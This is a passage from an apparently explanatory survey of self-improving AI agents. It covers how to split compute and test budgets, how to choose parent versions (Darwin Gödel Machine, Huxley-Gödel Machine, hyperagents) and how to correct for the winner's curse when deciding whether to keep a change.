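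On recorded answers from four benchmarks, the program often found a nearly optimal candidate at 1% to 2% of the cost of testing everything, and its stopping rule typically took effect at 1% to 10% of that cost. Thompson sampling did about as well on two of the benchmarks when all tests cost the same. But these candidates included entirely different models, which are much easier to tell apart than successive versions of one agent. Xie and colleagues also used the same benchmarks to choose the setting that weighs cost against quality, so a new task might need a different value.

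### Depth against breadth

An improver that builds on its own results faces another choice. It can develop one line of versions for many rounds (depth) or try many alternatives in each round (breadth). With C calls to the proposer, T rounds and N proposals per round:

C = T × N

In *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, Xing, He and colleagues (May 2026) measured this trade-off on three geometry problems, including packing 26 circles into a square. Small open models wrote programs to solve the problems. In each of T rounds, the models wrote N new programs, starting from the best one so far. The researchers ran each combination of T and N ten times and scaled the scores so that the best published solution scored 1.

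They summarized the results with a formula for the gap between the average score V and 1:

log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N

When c is clearly negative, depth and breadth make each other more useful, so a balanced split works best. For Qwen3-8B on a problem about spacing 16 points, the fitted values are β₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. With 512 calls, the best split under the formula is about 15 rounds of 33 proposals, which leaves a predicted gap of 0.04. The predicted gap is 0.15 for 512 rounds of one proposal and 0.09 for one round of 512 proposals. For circle packing, the fitted gap is 0.022 at the best split, 0.023 with all depth and 0.044 with all breadth, so depth is a safe choice.

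Xing and colleagues suggest that breadth helps when the model rarely produces the right kind of solution, because more attempts raise the chance that one starts with a promising approach, which depth can then refine. They describe their formula as a summary of these results, not a law, and an improver can't use it to determine in advance which kind of problem it has.

Even with the same budget split, some runs got stuck at low scores while others did well. Xing and colleagues therefore started ten runs in parallel and used a bandit algorithm to choose which one received the next call. Bandit algorithms, such as Thompson sampling, balance trying uncertain options against using ones that already look good. They report an average gain of 12.3% over the best competing evolutionary systems across eight combinations of model and problem.

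That figure compares the best of three bandit algorithms in each combination with the best of three competitors. Choosing the best algorithm afterward makes the gain look larger. Thompson sampling alone gained 10.9% by the same calculation, and giving the ten runs equal turns gained 5.6%. About half of Thompson sampling's gain therefore came from having several independent runs rather than from choosing among them.

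Thompson sampling's advantage over equal turns also came entirely from one problem, about triangles, where its leads of 0.16 and 0.24 were about the size of their standard errors. Starting several runs seems worthwhile, but the evidence for using a bandit to direct calls is weaker. The experiment also used exact scores that took almost no resources to compute. An agent's scores are noisy and take substantial resources to compute, so an improver has to decide how to divide its tests as well as its proposals.

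### EvalAlloc: cheap tests first, careful tests last

During the search, the proposer uses test results to choose which versions to build on, and at the end test results determine which version to keep. *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes EvalAlloc, a method that uses a different amount of testing for each purpose.

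The experiments tested the method with two existing improvement systems, ShinkaEvolve and AdaEvolve, on four benchmarks that involve answering questions, checking claims and following instructions. Each search produced about 80 candidates and had 300 tasks for choosing among them. Qwen3.5-9B did the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed the changes, and separate test tasks measured the final result.

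EvalAlloc has three stages:

1. **Warm-up.** Test the first ten candidates on all 300 tasks. Find the tasks that best separate them, which are those that some candidates pass and others fail.
2. **Search.** Test each later candidate on 60 tasks. Every candidate gets the same 54 informative tasks, plus six that the program picks individually. A statistical model fitted to the warm-up results predicts the other 240 outcomes.
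3. **Final comparison.** Apply successive halving to all the candidates, reusing the results from the search. The rounds use 30, 60, 120 and 300 tasks and keep 30, 15, 8 and finally one candidate.

With 80 candidates, the search takes 10 × 300 + 70 × 60 = 7,200 task runs. Testing every candidate on every task would take 80 × 300 = 24,000, so the search uses 30% as many runs. The final comparison adds roughly 4,000 runs.

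The statistical model solves a problem with comparing scores. Warm-up candidates have scores from all 300 tasks, while later candidates have scores from a selected group that may be harder or easier than average. Predicting the missing outcomes puts both on the same scale:

estimated score = (observed outcomes on the 60 tasks + predicted outcomes on the other 240) / 300

To see which parts of this design mattered, Luo and colleagues replayed 24 searches for which they had complete results. They checked how often a limited test correctly ordered pairs of candidates whose full scores differed by at most 3 points. They also measured how much worse the ten candidates ranked highest by the limited test were than the ten with the highest full scores.

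| Tasks for each later candidate | Score used | Close pairs ordered correctly | Shortfall of the apparent top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same informative tasks | With predictions | 73.2% | 0.43 points |
| Same informative tasks | Simple average | 69.8% | 1.02 |
| Different informative tasks | With predictions | 67.4% | 0.56 |
| Same random tasks | With predictions | 64.9% | 0.71 |
| Different random tasks | With predictions | 62.6% | 0.78 |

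Testing changes on the same tasks helps because paired comparisons have less noise, and using informative tasks helps further. These percentages are probably higher than an improver could expect when judging true quality, because the 60 observed results are also part of the 300-task score used as the right answer, which makes some of the agreement automatic.

The next table gives scores on the separate test tasks, averaged over three searches per benchmark. Cost is the number of task runs used, as a share of the number needed to test every proposal in full.

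| Method | ShinkaEvolve: score | Cost | AdaEvolve: score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tests, keep the last working version | 50.4 | 0% | 59.1 | 0% |
| Tests only for the final choice | 67.8 | 22% | 64.0 | 23% |
| Random half of the tasks | 69.1 | 42% | 68.9 | 49% |
| Brief test, then a full test for promising candidates | 69.5 | 47% | 70.1 | 56% |
| All tasks for every candidate | 69.7 | 84% | 70.9 | 99% |
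| EvalAlloc | 70.8 | 44% | 72.3 | 46% |

Full testing used less than 100% of the possible task runs because programs that failed to run used none. EvalAlloc scored higher than full testing in all eight combinations of system and benchmark. But its average leads of 1.1 and 1.4 points have standard errors of about 1.4 and 1.9, so the safer conclusion is that it did about as well with roughly half the task runs. The saving in tokens was smaller with ShinkaEvolve, where EvalAlloc used 52% of full testing's task runs but 65% of its tokens. Better candidates and more informative tasks both tended to use more tokens per run.

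Feedback during the search contributed more than the final comparison. A method that tested only at the end scored lower than EvalAlloc, by 3 points with ShinkaEvolve and by 8 points with AdaEvolve. Skipping the final comparison lowered the score with ShinkaEvolve by 1.7 points and reduced the cost from 44% to 27%. An improver with a very small budget could reasonably skip the final comparison, although it would have less evidence about the version it kept.

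Zeng and colleagues found that more accurate testing during the search led to better agents, which may seem to conflict with these results. Their systems used only 18 validation tasks, while EvalAlloc uses 60 chosen tasks and predicts the rest. Plausibly, a search needs a moderately accurate score and gains little from further accuracy. On the one benchmark where Luo and colleagues varied the search budget, 20% of the full cost worked about as well as 30%, and 40% brought no further gain.

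### A strong proposer or a strong solver

The budget also has to cover the models. A self-improving agent can use one model to propose edits and another, the solver, to do the tasks. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, tested which of the two affects the result more.

In one experiment, seven proposer models, ranging from Qwen3.5-9B to Claude Opus 4.6, wrote harness edits for each of three solvers on SWE-bench Verified, MCP-Atlas (a test of tool use) and SkillsBench. On each benchmark, the best proposer's average gain was at most 3.1 points higher than the worst's. The choice of solver mattered far more. On SWE-bench Verified, the weakest solver with its best proposer scored 40.0%, while the strongest solver with its worst proposer scored 75.2%.

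In a task about computer job logs, Opus 4.6 failed to filter for finished jobs and scored 0.67. Opus 4.6 and the smaller model Qwen3.5-9B each wrote a skill from earlier runs, and both skills contained the same five steps. Opus 4.6 scored 1.0 on the task with either skill. Writing down a missing step seems to require much less ability than completing the whole task.

Still, a difference of 3 points is large when the gains are small. On MCP-Atlas, the best proposer raised the score by 3.6 points and the worst by 0.6. The tests were also too noisy to rank the proposers reliably. SkillsBench has only 86 tasks, so one task is worth 1.2 points. The scores include tasks that the solver attempted before most of the harness edits were made, which probably makes the proposers look more alike.

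The experiment allowed edits to skills, and on MCP-Atlas also to prompts and memory, but not to tools or control code. Proposer strength may matter more when the edits are programs. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models* (2026), a cheaper Gemini model could run more rounds of improvement than a stronger one on the same budget, but it produced worse final harnesses because its diagnoses and edits were weaker. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) recommends cheap proposers for exploration and stronger ones when the chosen harness must be reliably better. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models improve harnesses, finds that the gains depend on the task and are often too similar to rank the models.

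The way an improver organizes its search can help regardless of the proposer. *Causal Improvement Graph for Agentic Harness Optimization* (2026) kept the solver fixed and gave each of five proposers eight candidates to test. Its method beat the baseline with all five, by varying amounts.

The price of testing matters as much as the proposer's ability when choosing which model should propose changes. Suppose testing a candidate change takes $100 in task runs, and writing it takes $5 with an expensive model or 50 cents with a cheap one. A budget of $2,100 then covers 20 candidates with the expensive model or about 21 with the cheap one, so even slightly better proposals would justify the expensive model. If a brief test takes only $6, the same budget covers about 190 candidates with the expensive model or 320 with the cheap one, which makes the cheap model more attractive.

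The solver's price has a much larger effect because it applies to every task run, during testing and afterward. Lin, Wu and colleagues recommend spending on the solver, which makes sense when the goal is the highest final score. But strong solvers often gain less from harness editing than mid-level ones. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.6 rose by at most 3.6 points from 74.2%, while Qwen3-235B rose by up to 19.3 points from 20.7%. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026) cites Meta-Harness and HarnessX as also helping weaker solvers more.

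Very weak solvers are an exception. Qwen3-32B gained only 4.4 points from a base of 3.6%. It loaded a skill in a quarter of its SkillsBench runs, and in those runs it followed the skill's instructions only 14% of the time, compared with 76% for Opus 4.6. If a solver doesn't follow a simple new instruction to the end of a task, the money for a long harness search is better spent on a stronger solver or on training, so this is worth checking first.

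### When to stop

An improver should stop when the next batch of tests is worth less than it costs, by the value-of-computation rule. The hard part is predicting what the next batch will achieve. A common approach is to fit a curve to the progress so far and extend it. Li fitted this one to the best score after N experiments in the dashcam study:

best score ≈ a − bN⁻ᶜ

Here a is the score the search would eventually approach, and bN⁻ᶜ is the remaining gap. Li's estimate of c is 0.11. To halve the gap, the number of experiments has to grow by a factor of:

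2^(1/c) = 2^(1/0.11) ≈ 545

Doubling the number of experiments closes only about 7% of the remaining gap. After 100 experiments, halving the gap that remains would take about 54,500 experiments in total.

This prediction is very sensitive to the exponent c. The factor is 1,024 if c is 0.10, about 323 if it is 0.12, and 32 if it is 0.20. The exponent may be inaccurate even though the curve fits Li's data closely (R² = 0.93). A best-so-far score never falls, so many smooth curves fit it well, and each point depends on the ones before it.

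The ceiling a is also uncertain, because the estimate lies far beyond anything the agents achieved. According to the fitted curve, 36% of the gap between the first experiment's result and the ceiling would still remain after 10,000 experiments. The data also come from a single campaign, whose published scores are inconsistent, so 0.11 may not hold for other improvers.

A fitted curve is more useful for a short forecast than for predicting the final score. Suppose an agent has tested 100 candidates and appears to be 10 points below its ceiling. With an exponent of c = 0.11, the next 100 candidates would add about 0.7 points and cost $20,000 at the $200 per version that Robeyns and colleagues paid. With c = 0.5, they would add 2.9 points for the same money. If stopping is right under one plausible exponent and wrong under another, the improver can run a smaller batch of tests to help decide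 whether to spend the full amount.

Stopping after a fixed number of failures is simpler, but the number needs to grow during the search. If candidates are independent and equally promising, and the tests are exact, the chance that none of the next m candidates beats the best of the first n is:

n / (n + m)

After 20 candidates, there is a 67% chance that the next ten will all fail, even if nothing about the search has changed. After 100, the chance is 91%. A long run of failures therefore doesn't show that no improvements are left, but it may still be a good reason to stop, because it means that improvements now take many attempts to find.

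A lucky incumbent score can also stall a search, so the improver should retest the incumbent before deciding to stop. The retest takes only as many runs as testing one more candidate. If the score stays about the same, the improver can try a different kind of change, such as adding a tool after a series of prompt edits, because past results from prompt edits are a poor guide to how much a tool would help.

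## Choosing versions that will keep improving

Before each round, an improver has to choose a version to build on. A good parent is one whose descendants do well, and it may not be the version with the highest score. Robeyns and colleagues always let the highest-scoring version write the next one, but a score only measures how well a version does its own tasks. A version may score well by relying on many special cases that make its code hard to revise. Another may have gained a more precise file editor, which adds little to its own score but makes every later revision more reliable. The top score may also be luck, in which case the next versions all start from a mediocre parent.

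### Keeping every working version

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in 2025, keeps an archive of versions so that it never depends on a single line of descent. It starts with one coding agent, which has a command shell and a basic file editor, and runs for 80 iterations:

1. A fixed rule picks a parent from the archive.
2. A model reads the parent's test logs and proposes one new feature.
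3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and 50 more if it can still edit code. On SWE-bench Verified, an agent that passes over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks in the top two attempts another 140.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The rule for picking parents favors agents with high scores and few children. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, describe a successor that uses a similar rule and give its formula:

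weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − m))) × 1 / (1 + number of children)

Scores run from 0 to 1, and m is the average of the three highest scores in the archive. An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. If m is 0.50, an agent that scores 0.50 and has four children has a weight of 0.10, while one that scores 0.40 and has no children has a weight of 0.27. The lower-scoring agent is therefore nearly three times as likely to become the next parent. Even an agent that scores 0.20 has a small chance.

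The best agent from the run scored 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, up from 20.0%. Two of its ancestors, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. An improver that built only on the best version so far would have abandoned that line. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score on the 50 selection tasks rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. On the full benchmark, the same agent scored 30.7% and the original scored 14.2%, so the winner's curse probably inflated the 38.0% score.

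Zhang, Hu and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. Without the archive, each agent revised the latest working version, and a single bad revision held back all later versions. When the original agent wrote all the revisions, progress soon slowed. These results support keeping old versions and letting the agent that writes the revisions improve. They don't show that the archive is better than always revising the best version, because the run without an archive revised the latest one.

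The improvements also carried over to a different model and a different benchmark. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the search had not used, the final agent solved 59.5% of 200 SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original. On Polyglot, the agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9%, twice the original's score. But a single SWE-bench run took about two weeks.

The Polyglot result matters more now that SWE-bench Verified has lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. Faulty tests affect parent and child alike, so a 30-point rise on the same tasks is still informative, but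 a difference of two or three points between strong agents is much less so.

### How well a score predicts descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that codes better should also be better at revising itself, because revising an agent's code is itself a coding task. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* using finished searches. For each agent with descendants, they found the highest score among its descendants, excluding the agent's own score. They then measured how strongly different predictors correlated with that highest score.

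| Predictor | Search that produced the versions | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own score | Method of Robeyns and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Agent's own score | Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Pooled results of its descendants | Huxley-Gödel Machine | 0.78 | 0.63 |

In both searches, an agent's own score only weakly predicted its ability to produce good descendants. Wang and colleagues call this ability "metaproductivity" and the weak relationship the "metaproductivity-performance mismatch".

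Noise could explain part of the mismatch. On 60 tasks, chance shifts a score by about 6.5 points. If the agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 points, their scores would correlate with later success at only about 0.6, even if true ability predicted it perfectly. Pooling combines more tests, so it would predict better even if the best agents were always the best parents.

The comparison also favors pooling in other ways. Each row comes from a different search, so the predictors were not tested on the same set of agents. The figures also give more weight to predictions based on more tests. Without that weighting, the SWE-bench correlations are much closer, at 0.51 for pooling and 0.41 to 0.44 for the agents' own scores. Wang and colleagues excluded the branch containing the best descendant so that its results would not enter the prediction, but they calculated the pooled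 results at the end of the search, when the other branches were complete. The high correlation therefore shows that branches of one family tend to resemble each other, which is a weaker finding than early results predicting later ones.

### Pooling a family's results

Biologists call an ancestor and all its descendants a clade. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, named partly after the biologist Julian Huxley, rates each agent by the results of its whole clade:

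pooled rate = tests passed by the agent and its descendants / all tests they attempted

In this invented family tree, the original agent has two children, A and B, each with two children of its own. Every version has attempted 60 tasks.

| Version | Tests passed | Score | Pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33 | 55% | 78 / 180 = 43% |
| A1, child of A | 21 | 35% | 35% |
| A2, child of A | 24 | 40% | 40% |
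| B | 27 | 45% | 89 / 180 = 49% |
| B1, child of B | 30 | 50% | 50% |
| B2, child of B | 32 | 53% | 53% |

B is a better parent than A, even though it scores 10 points lower. A has the highest score of all six versions, so an improver that always revises the best version would revise A again. But both of A's children scored much lower than A, averaging 37.5%, while both of B's scored higher than B, averaging 51.7%. If the true scores of siblings typically vary by 4 points around these averages, B's next child has about a 20% chance of beating 55%, and A's next child has almost no chance.

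A new agent has no children, so its pooled rate is just its own score and can't show whether it will be a good parent. The pooled rate can also undervalue a good ancestor that has had one disastrous branch, although the search limits the damage by testing weak agents less.

### Choosing what to revise and what to test

The search picks parents by Thompson sampling, with each agent's draw coming from this distribution:

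Beta(τ × (1 + passes), τ × (1 + failures))

Passes and failures are counted across the whole clade. The factor τ is the total budget divided by what remains, so it starts at 1 and rises as the budget is used. As τ rises, the search becomes less likely to choose families that look weak. In the family tree, B's draw beats A's about 88% of the time at the start, and about 95% of the time when half the budget is left (τ = 2). B1 and B2 are also candidates, so the next revision would most likely be in B's family.

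Earlier systems tested each new agent as soon as they created it. An agent that failed its first nine tasks could keep using up tests while a more promising older agent got none. The Huxley-Gödel Machine makes creating and testing separate decisions. Each test is one task run, and a second round of Thompson sampling, based on each agent's own results, chooses which agent gets it. The search creates another agent only when:

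number of agents ≤ (number of tests so far)^0.6

After 100 tests, this allows about 16 agents, and after 800 tests about 55. Testing every agent on 60 tasks would cover only 13 agents in 800 tests. Making each decision separately also lets many processors work at once, because each processor can start another revision or test as soon as it finishes its last one.

When tests run in parallel, easy tasks usually finish first, so a new agent's early results look too good. Wang and colleagues saw many agents pass nearly all of their first ten tasks, but their pass rates then fell quickly. The effect had almost disappeared after 50 tasks.

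The search therefore makes its final choice cautiously, keeping the agent with the highest first percentile, which is the success rate that the agent has an estimated 99% chance of exceeding. An agent that passed 5 of 5 tests has a first percentile of 46%, while one that passed 40 of 60 has a first percentile of about 52%, so the search would keep the second.

### The link to the Gödel machine

Wang and colleagues also connect their measure to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. They define an agent's true value as a parent, its clade metaproductivity, as:

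CMP(a) = E[ highest utility in the clade of a when the budget runs out ]

They prove that an improver with access to the true CMP could reproduce a Gödel machine's decisions, under these assumptions:

- Only the quality of the final agent counts, and nothing earned along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or on what happened before.
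- The budget is finite and known, and each revision uses exactly one unit of it.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- The proof searcher knows the utility function completely, so it doesn't need tests.

The proof is short because this version of the Gödel machine has few options. At each step it keeps either a parent or one child, and can never return to the other. Every agent it can later reach descends from the one it keeps. An agent's CMP is therefore the expected final result of keeping that agent, so keeping the one with the higher CMP is optimal.

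The Huxley-Gödel Machine doesn't satisfy these conditions. It needs tests that use much of its budget, and it can return to any earlier agent. It also replaces CMP, the expected best result in the future, with an average of past results. The theorem gives a reason to look at an agent's descendants, but it doesn't guarantee that pooling their results works well.

### What the search achieved

Wang and colleagues gave three methods the same starting agent and up to 800 task runs on each benchmark.

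| Method | SWE-bench, 60 tasks | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| Method of Robeyns and colleagues | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

On each benchmark, the Huxley-Gödel Machine beat the Darwin Gödel Machine by about two tasks, well within the noise. The scores also come from tasks that guided the search. The savings in processor time are much larger, but they come at least partly from running revisions and tests in parallel, which doesn't depend on how the search picks parents. On SWE-bench, the method of Robeyns and colleagues stopped making progress after 360 task runs because its inputs had grown too long for the model.

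A larger run, which used all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems and 8,000 task runs, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4% with GPT-5 mini. Wang and colleagues then tested the final agent on SWE-bench Lite, leaving out the 93 problems that the two sets share. On the remaining 207, it scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed agent. With GPT-5, it solved one problem fewer than SWE-agent.

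This is fair evidence that the search produced a useful agent. It doesn't show that choosing parents by their descendants was responsible, because no other search method had the same budget in the larger run. A direct test would change only the rule for picking parents.

### Letting the agent revise its improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine lets an agent rewrite its own code but not the human-written prompt that turns test logs into proposals. The prompt is also specific to coding. If the agent reviewed research papers instead, getting better at reviewing would not make it better at revising code.

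Zhang, Zhao and colleagues responded by putting two agents in one editable program, which they call a hyperagent. The task agent does the tasks, and the meta agent revises the program, including its own code. The meta agent's initial instruction is little more than to modify any part of the code. The model, tasks, scoring and number of iterations stay fixed, as does the rule for picking parents in the main experiments.

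Before each revision, the program gives the meta agent the number of iterations left so that the agent can adapt its strategy. For instance, it can start a run by building tools for later revisions and look for immediate gains near the end.

The researchers ran each method five times. In each run, the agent worked on two kinds of task at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. The table shows median scores on held-out tasks.

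| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| The same, with the original meta agent making every revision | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| The same, without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with its coding prompt | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine with a prompt rewritten for this work | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Existing solution designed by people | 0.630 | 0.348 |

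The zeros for paper review are misleading, because the starting agent scored zero for not answering in the required format. Tossing a coin in the right format would have scored 0.50, so much of the rise to 0.710 came from learning how to submit an answer. Hyperagents' lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine with a rewritten prompt was not statistically significant for either kind of work. Their clearest benefit is that they did about as well without anyone rewriting the prompt. On Polyglot, they also performed about as well as the original Darwin Gödel Machine.

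### What transferred to a new task

Hyperagents that improve on these tasks may just have better task agents. To test whether they had also become better at improving task agents, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues gave them the unfamiliar task of grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. They froze each meta agent, let it create 50 new task agents, and measured how much the best one improved on the starting agent's held-out score, a measure they call imp@50.

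The hyperagent chosen from each earlier run was the one that a descendant had improved on most, with gains counting for less the more generations they took. This method also rates a parent by its descendants, but unlike the pooled rate, it favors a parent with one outstanding descendant even if the others are poor.

They then separated the effects of the two parts, again reporting medians:

| | Original meta agent | Transferred meta agent |
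|---|---|---|
| Original task agent | 0.0 | 0.620 |
| Transferred task agent | 0.100 | 0.630 |

Almost all the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. Meta agents from the Darwin Gödel Machine with a rewritten prompt gained nothing on the same test.

The transferred meta agents had built tools to track their own work. One wrote code that compares the average of the last five scores with the average of the five before. Another kept notes on its paper reviewers, recording that one was 63% accurate but accepted too few papers, a more balanced one was 61% accurate, and a later revision had overcorrected and accepted 94% of papers. With 100 tasks per score, the difference between 63% and 61% is noise, so notes like these can preserve false lessons as well as true ones. The 94% acceptance rate is a much clearer sign of a problem.

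The gain of 0.63 again started from a score of zero caused by the wrong answer format, so it overstates how much the grading improved. A longer experiment, in which the meta agents could keep revising themselves, gives a better idea of the lasting benefit. After 200 iterations, the transferred hyperagents reached 0.640 and the original one reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant. Transfer seems to have saved time without clearly raising the final score.

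In another test, a transferred meta agent started from a working, human-designed grader, and accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This four-point gain is a more realistic guide to what such an improver can add to a good agent.

### Learning from the work of revising

Testing an agent on benchmark tasks is expensive, and *SelfSearch* (Yang, Kong and Jo, 2026) examines whether an agent can improve without them. The agent learns from records of its own earlier revisions, which include its reasoning, tool calls, results and code changes. It can still check that its code runs, but it sees no benchmark tasks or scores until the search is over.

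The search keeps two lines of versions for ten generations. One line's instructions are to look for missing abilities, and the other's are to get better at changing course when a plan fails. In each generation, each line's agent reads both lines' records from the previous generation, then revises its own code.

The agents found real problems to fix in the records. One agent shortened long search results by cutting out the middle, which sometimes hid the text it was looking for. An agent from the other line noticed this in the record and centered each excerpt on the match. In the next generation, the first agent's line reproduced the fault and adopted the fix.

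The table compares the starting agent with the average of the two final agents. Separate models revised the agents and did the tasks.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Luna: start | After search | DeepSeek V4 Flash: start | After search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, 120 tasks | 75.0% | 76.2% | 81.7% | 86.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual, 60 tasks | 53.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, 89 tasks | 43.8% | 50.0% | 65.2% | 72.5% |

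All six averages rose, and the searches cost only $6.52 with GPT models and $4.03 with DeepSeek models. But each family of models had only one search, so it's unclear how much the results of a second would differ. The individual agents' gains were also uneven. On Terminal-Bench with GPT-5.6 Luna, one agent gained 11.2 points and the other 1.1.

Yang, Kong and Jo also swapped the models that did the tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, agents from the GPT search scored 83.3% and 85.0% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, compared with 81.7% for the starting agent. Agents from the DeepSeek search scored 79.2% and 76.7% with GPT-5.6 Luna, compared with 75.0% for the starting agent. All four agents scored higher than the starting agent, but the smallest gain was only two tasks.

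SelfSearch was compared with two searches that used scores. One always revised the latest version, and the other chose parents from an archive. SelfSearch got similar results for 13% to 53% less money. However, these baselines were a weak form of score-guided search, because they chose versions using only ten tasks, so a single task moved the score by 10 points. The budgets were also unequal, as the paper acknowledges, and SelfSearch ends with two agents, so choosing between them takes more tests.

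The evidence that records and a changing improver caused the gains is also weak. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the records lowered the average by 2.1 points with the GPT models and 2.9 with the DeepSeek models. Having the original agent make every revision lowered it by 1.7 and 2.9 points, respectively. A 2.9-point drop, the largest of these, equals seven of 240 task runs.

SelfSearch gives an example of how scores can miss a useful change. One line of agents built a tool for reading the long records of earlier revisions, and both lines then used and refined it. The tool may have made the agents better at making improvements, but neither final agent used it in any of the 269 benchmark tasks, so a search that kept only changes with higher scores would have had no basis for keeping it.

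### A fair test of an improver

A better final agent doesn't prove that the improver got better, because the improver may have had an easier starting point or more resources. A fair comparison gives both improvers the same starting agents and the same budget, and compares the versions they produce:

value of an improver = average of (held-out score of the final version − held-out score of the starting version)

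In practice, the test needs the following:

1. Freeze both improvers, so that neither changes during the test.
2. Include starting agents that already work. Otherwise, an improver can score well just by fixing the answer format.
3. Set the budget in money or tokens, and include both proposals and tests. Fifty iterations are not a fixed budget if one improver makes more model calls per iteration, as a hyperagent can learn to do.
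4. Use the same rule to pick each final version, then score it on held-out tasks.
5. Repeat the whole search several times and compare at several budgets, since an improver with a head start may lose its lead later.

Detecting a 5-point difference between two improvers would take about 11 searches per improver, given the standard deviation of 4.1 points that Zeng and colleagues found on Terminal-Bench. At 800 task runs per search and $2 per run, the test would cost about $35,000.

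The comparison should also include a simple alternative. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) simulates a program that learns a rule by asking a teacher questions and can revise how it chooses them. Halfway through, the most common type of input changes. While still learning, the revised program could guarantee an average of 50% of answers, compared with 9% for a program that stayed fixed. But a program that restarted its search from scratch reached 45%, and a simple rule that chose the most useful next question did better than all three with less computing. Comparing the revised program only with the fixed one would have greatly overstated the value of self-revision.

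AI companies' measures of their own progress don't meet this standard. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the ratings behind these figures came from Anthropic's own models. The figures don't compare Claude's results with what people or older models would have achieved from the same starting point on the same budget. A company could hand a quarter of its research to AI without progressing any faster, and Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its own pace. A more direct test would give an older and a newer Claude model the same research projects and computing budget, then have independent evaluators compare the systems they produce.

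## Deciding whether to keep a change

After testing a batch of candidates, an improver has to decide whether the top-scoring one should replace the current version. Most systems replace it if the candidate scored higher. But the winner's curse inflates the top score, and most proposed changes may do harm, so an improver that follows this rule can get steadily worse while its log records gains.

### How much of the winner's lead is real

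Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, treat each decision as a choice among K noisy measurements. The candidates' true effects vary around an average of μ, with a standard deviation of s. Testing adds an error with a standard deviation of e:

measured gain = true effect + error

Suppose first that each candidate's error is independent of the others. The measured gains then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). As in the earlier budget calculation, the best of K candidates leads the average by κ standard deviations, where κ is about 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. Therefore:

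measured lead of the best candidate over the average one = κ × √(s² + e²)

real part of that lead = measured lead × s² / (s² + e²)

The fraction in the second line is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If true effects have a spread of 1 point and noise has a spread of 5, the top-scoring of four candidates leads the average by about 5.25 points, but 1/26 of that lead, or 0.2 points, is real. With sixteen candidates, the measured lead grows to 9 points and the real part to 0.35.

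A candidate can also outscore the others and still be worse than the incumbent. If the average change lowers the score by 1 point, the highest-scoring of the four appears to beat the incumbent by about 4.25 points but is actually 0.8 points worse.

The bias is larger among accepted changes alone. A single candidate that is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent, again with 5 points of noise, still scores higher 16% of the time. When it does, its measured gain overstates its true effect by an average of 7.6 points.

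### Errors that all the candidates share

In practice, the errors are not independent, because every candidate is compared with the same incumbent on the same tasks. If the incumbent scored 3 points too low by chance, every candidate's gain looks 3 points larger than it is. The candidates' ranking stays the same, but the top one may be kept when it shouldn't be.

Hu and Tang split the error into a shared part, with variance c², and a part specific to each candidate, with variance d². The best estimate of a candidate's true effect is then:

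estimate = μ + [s² / (s² + d²)] × (its measured gain − the batch average) + [s² / (s² + d² + Kc²)] × (the batch average − μ)

The last term heavily discounts a high batch average. Suppose half the noise variance in the example is shared, which is close to what Hu and Tang measured. Four candidates beat the incumbent by an average of 7 points, and the best beats it by 10. The estimate for the best candidate is −1 + 0.22 + 0.13, or −0.65 points, so the improver should reject it. When every candidate beats the incumbent, the most likely explanation in this example is that the incumbent's score was low by chance, and retesting it is the response that uses the least of the budget.

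### How large a gain to demand

The improver should keep the best candidate only if its estimated true effect is positive. With independent errors, this is the same as requiring the measured gain to exceed a threshold:

threshold = −μ × e² / s²

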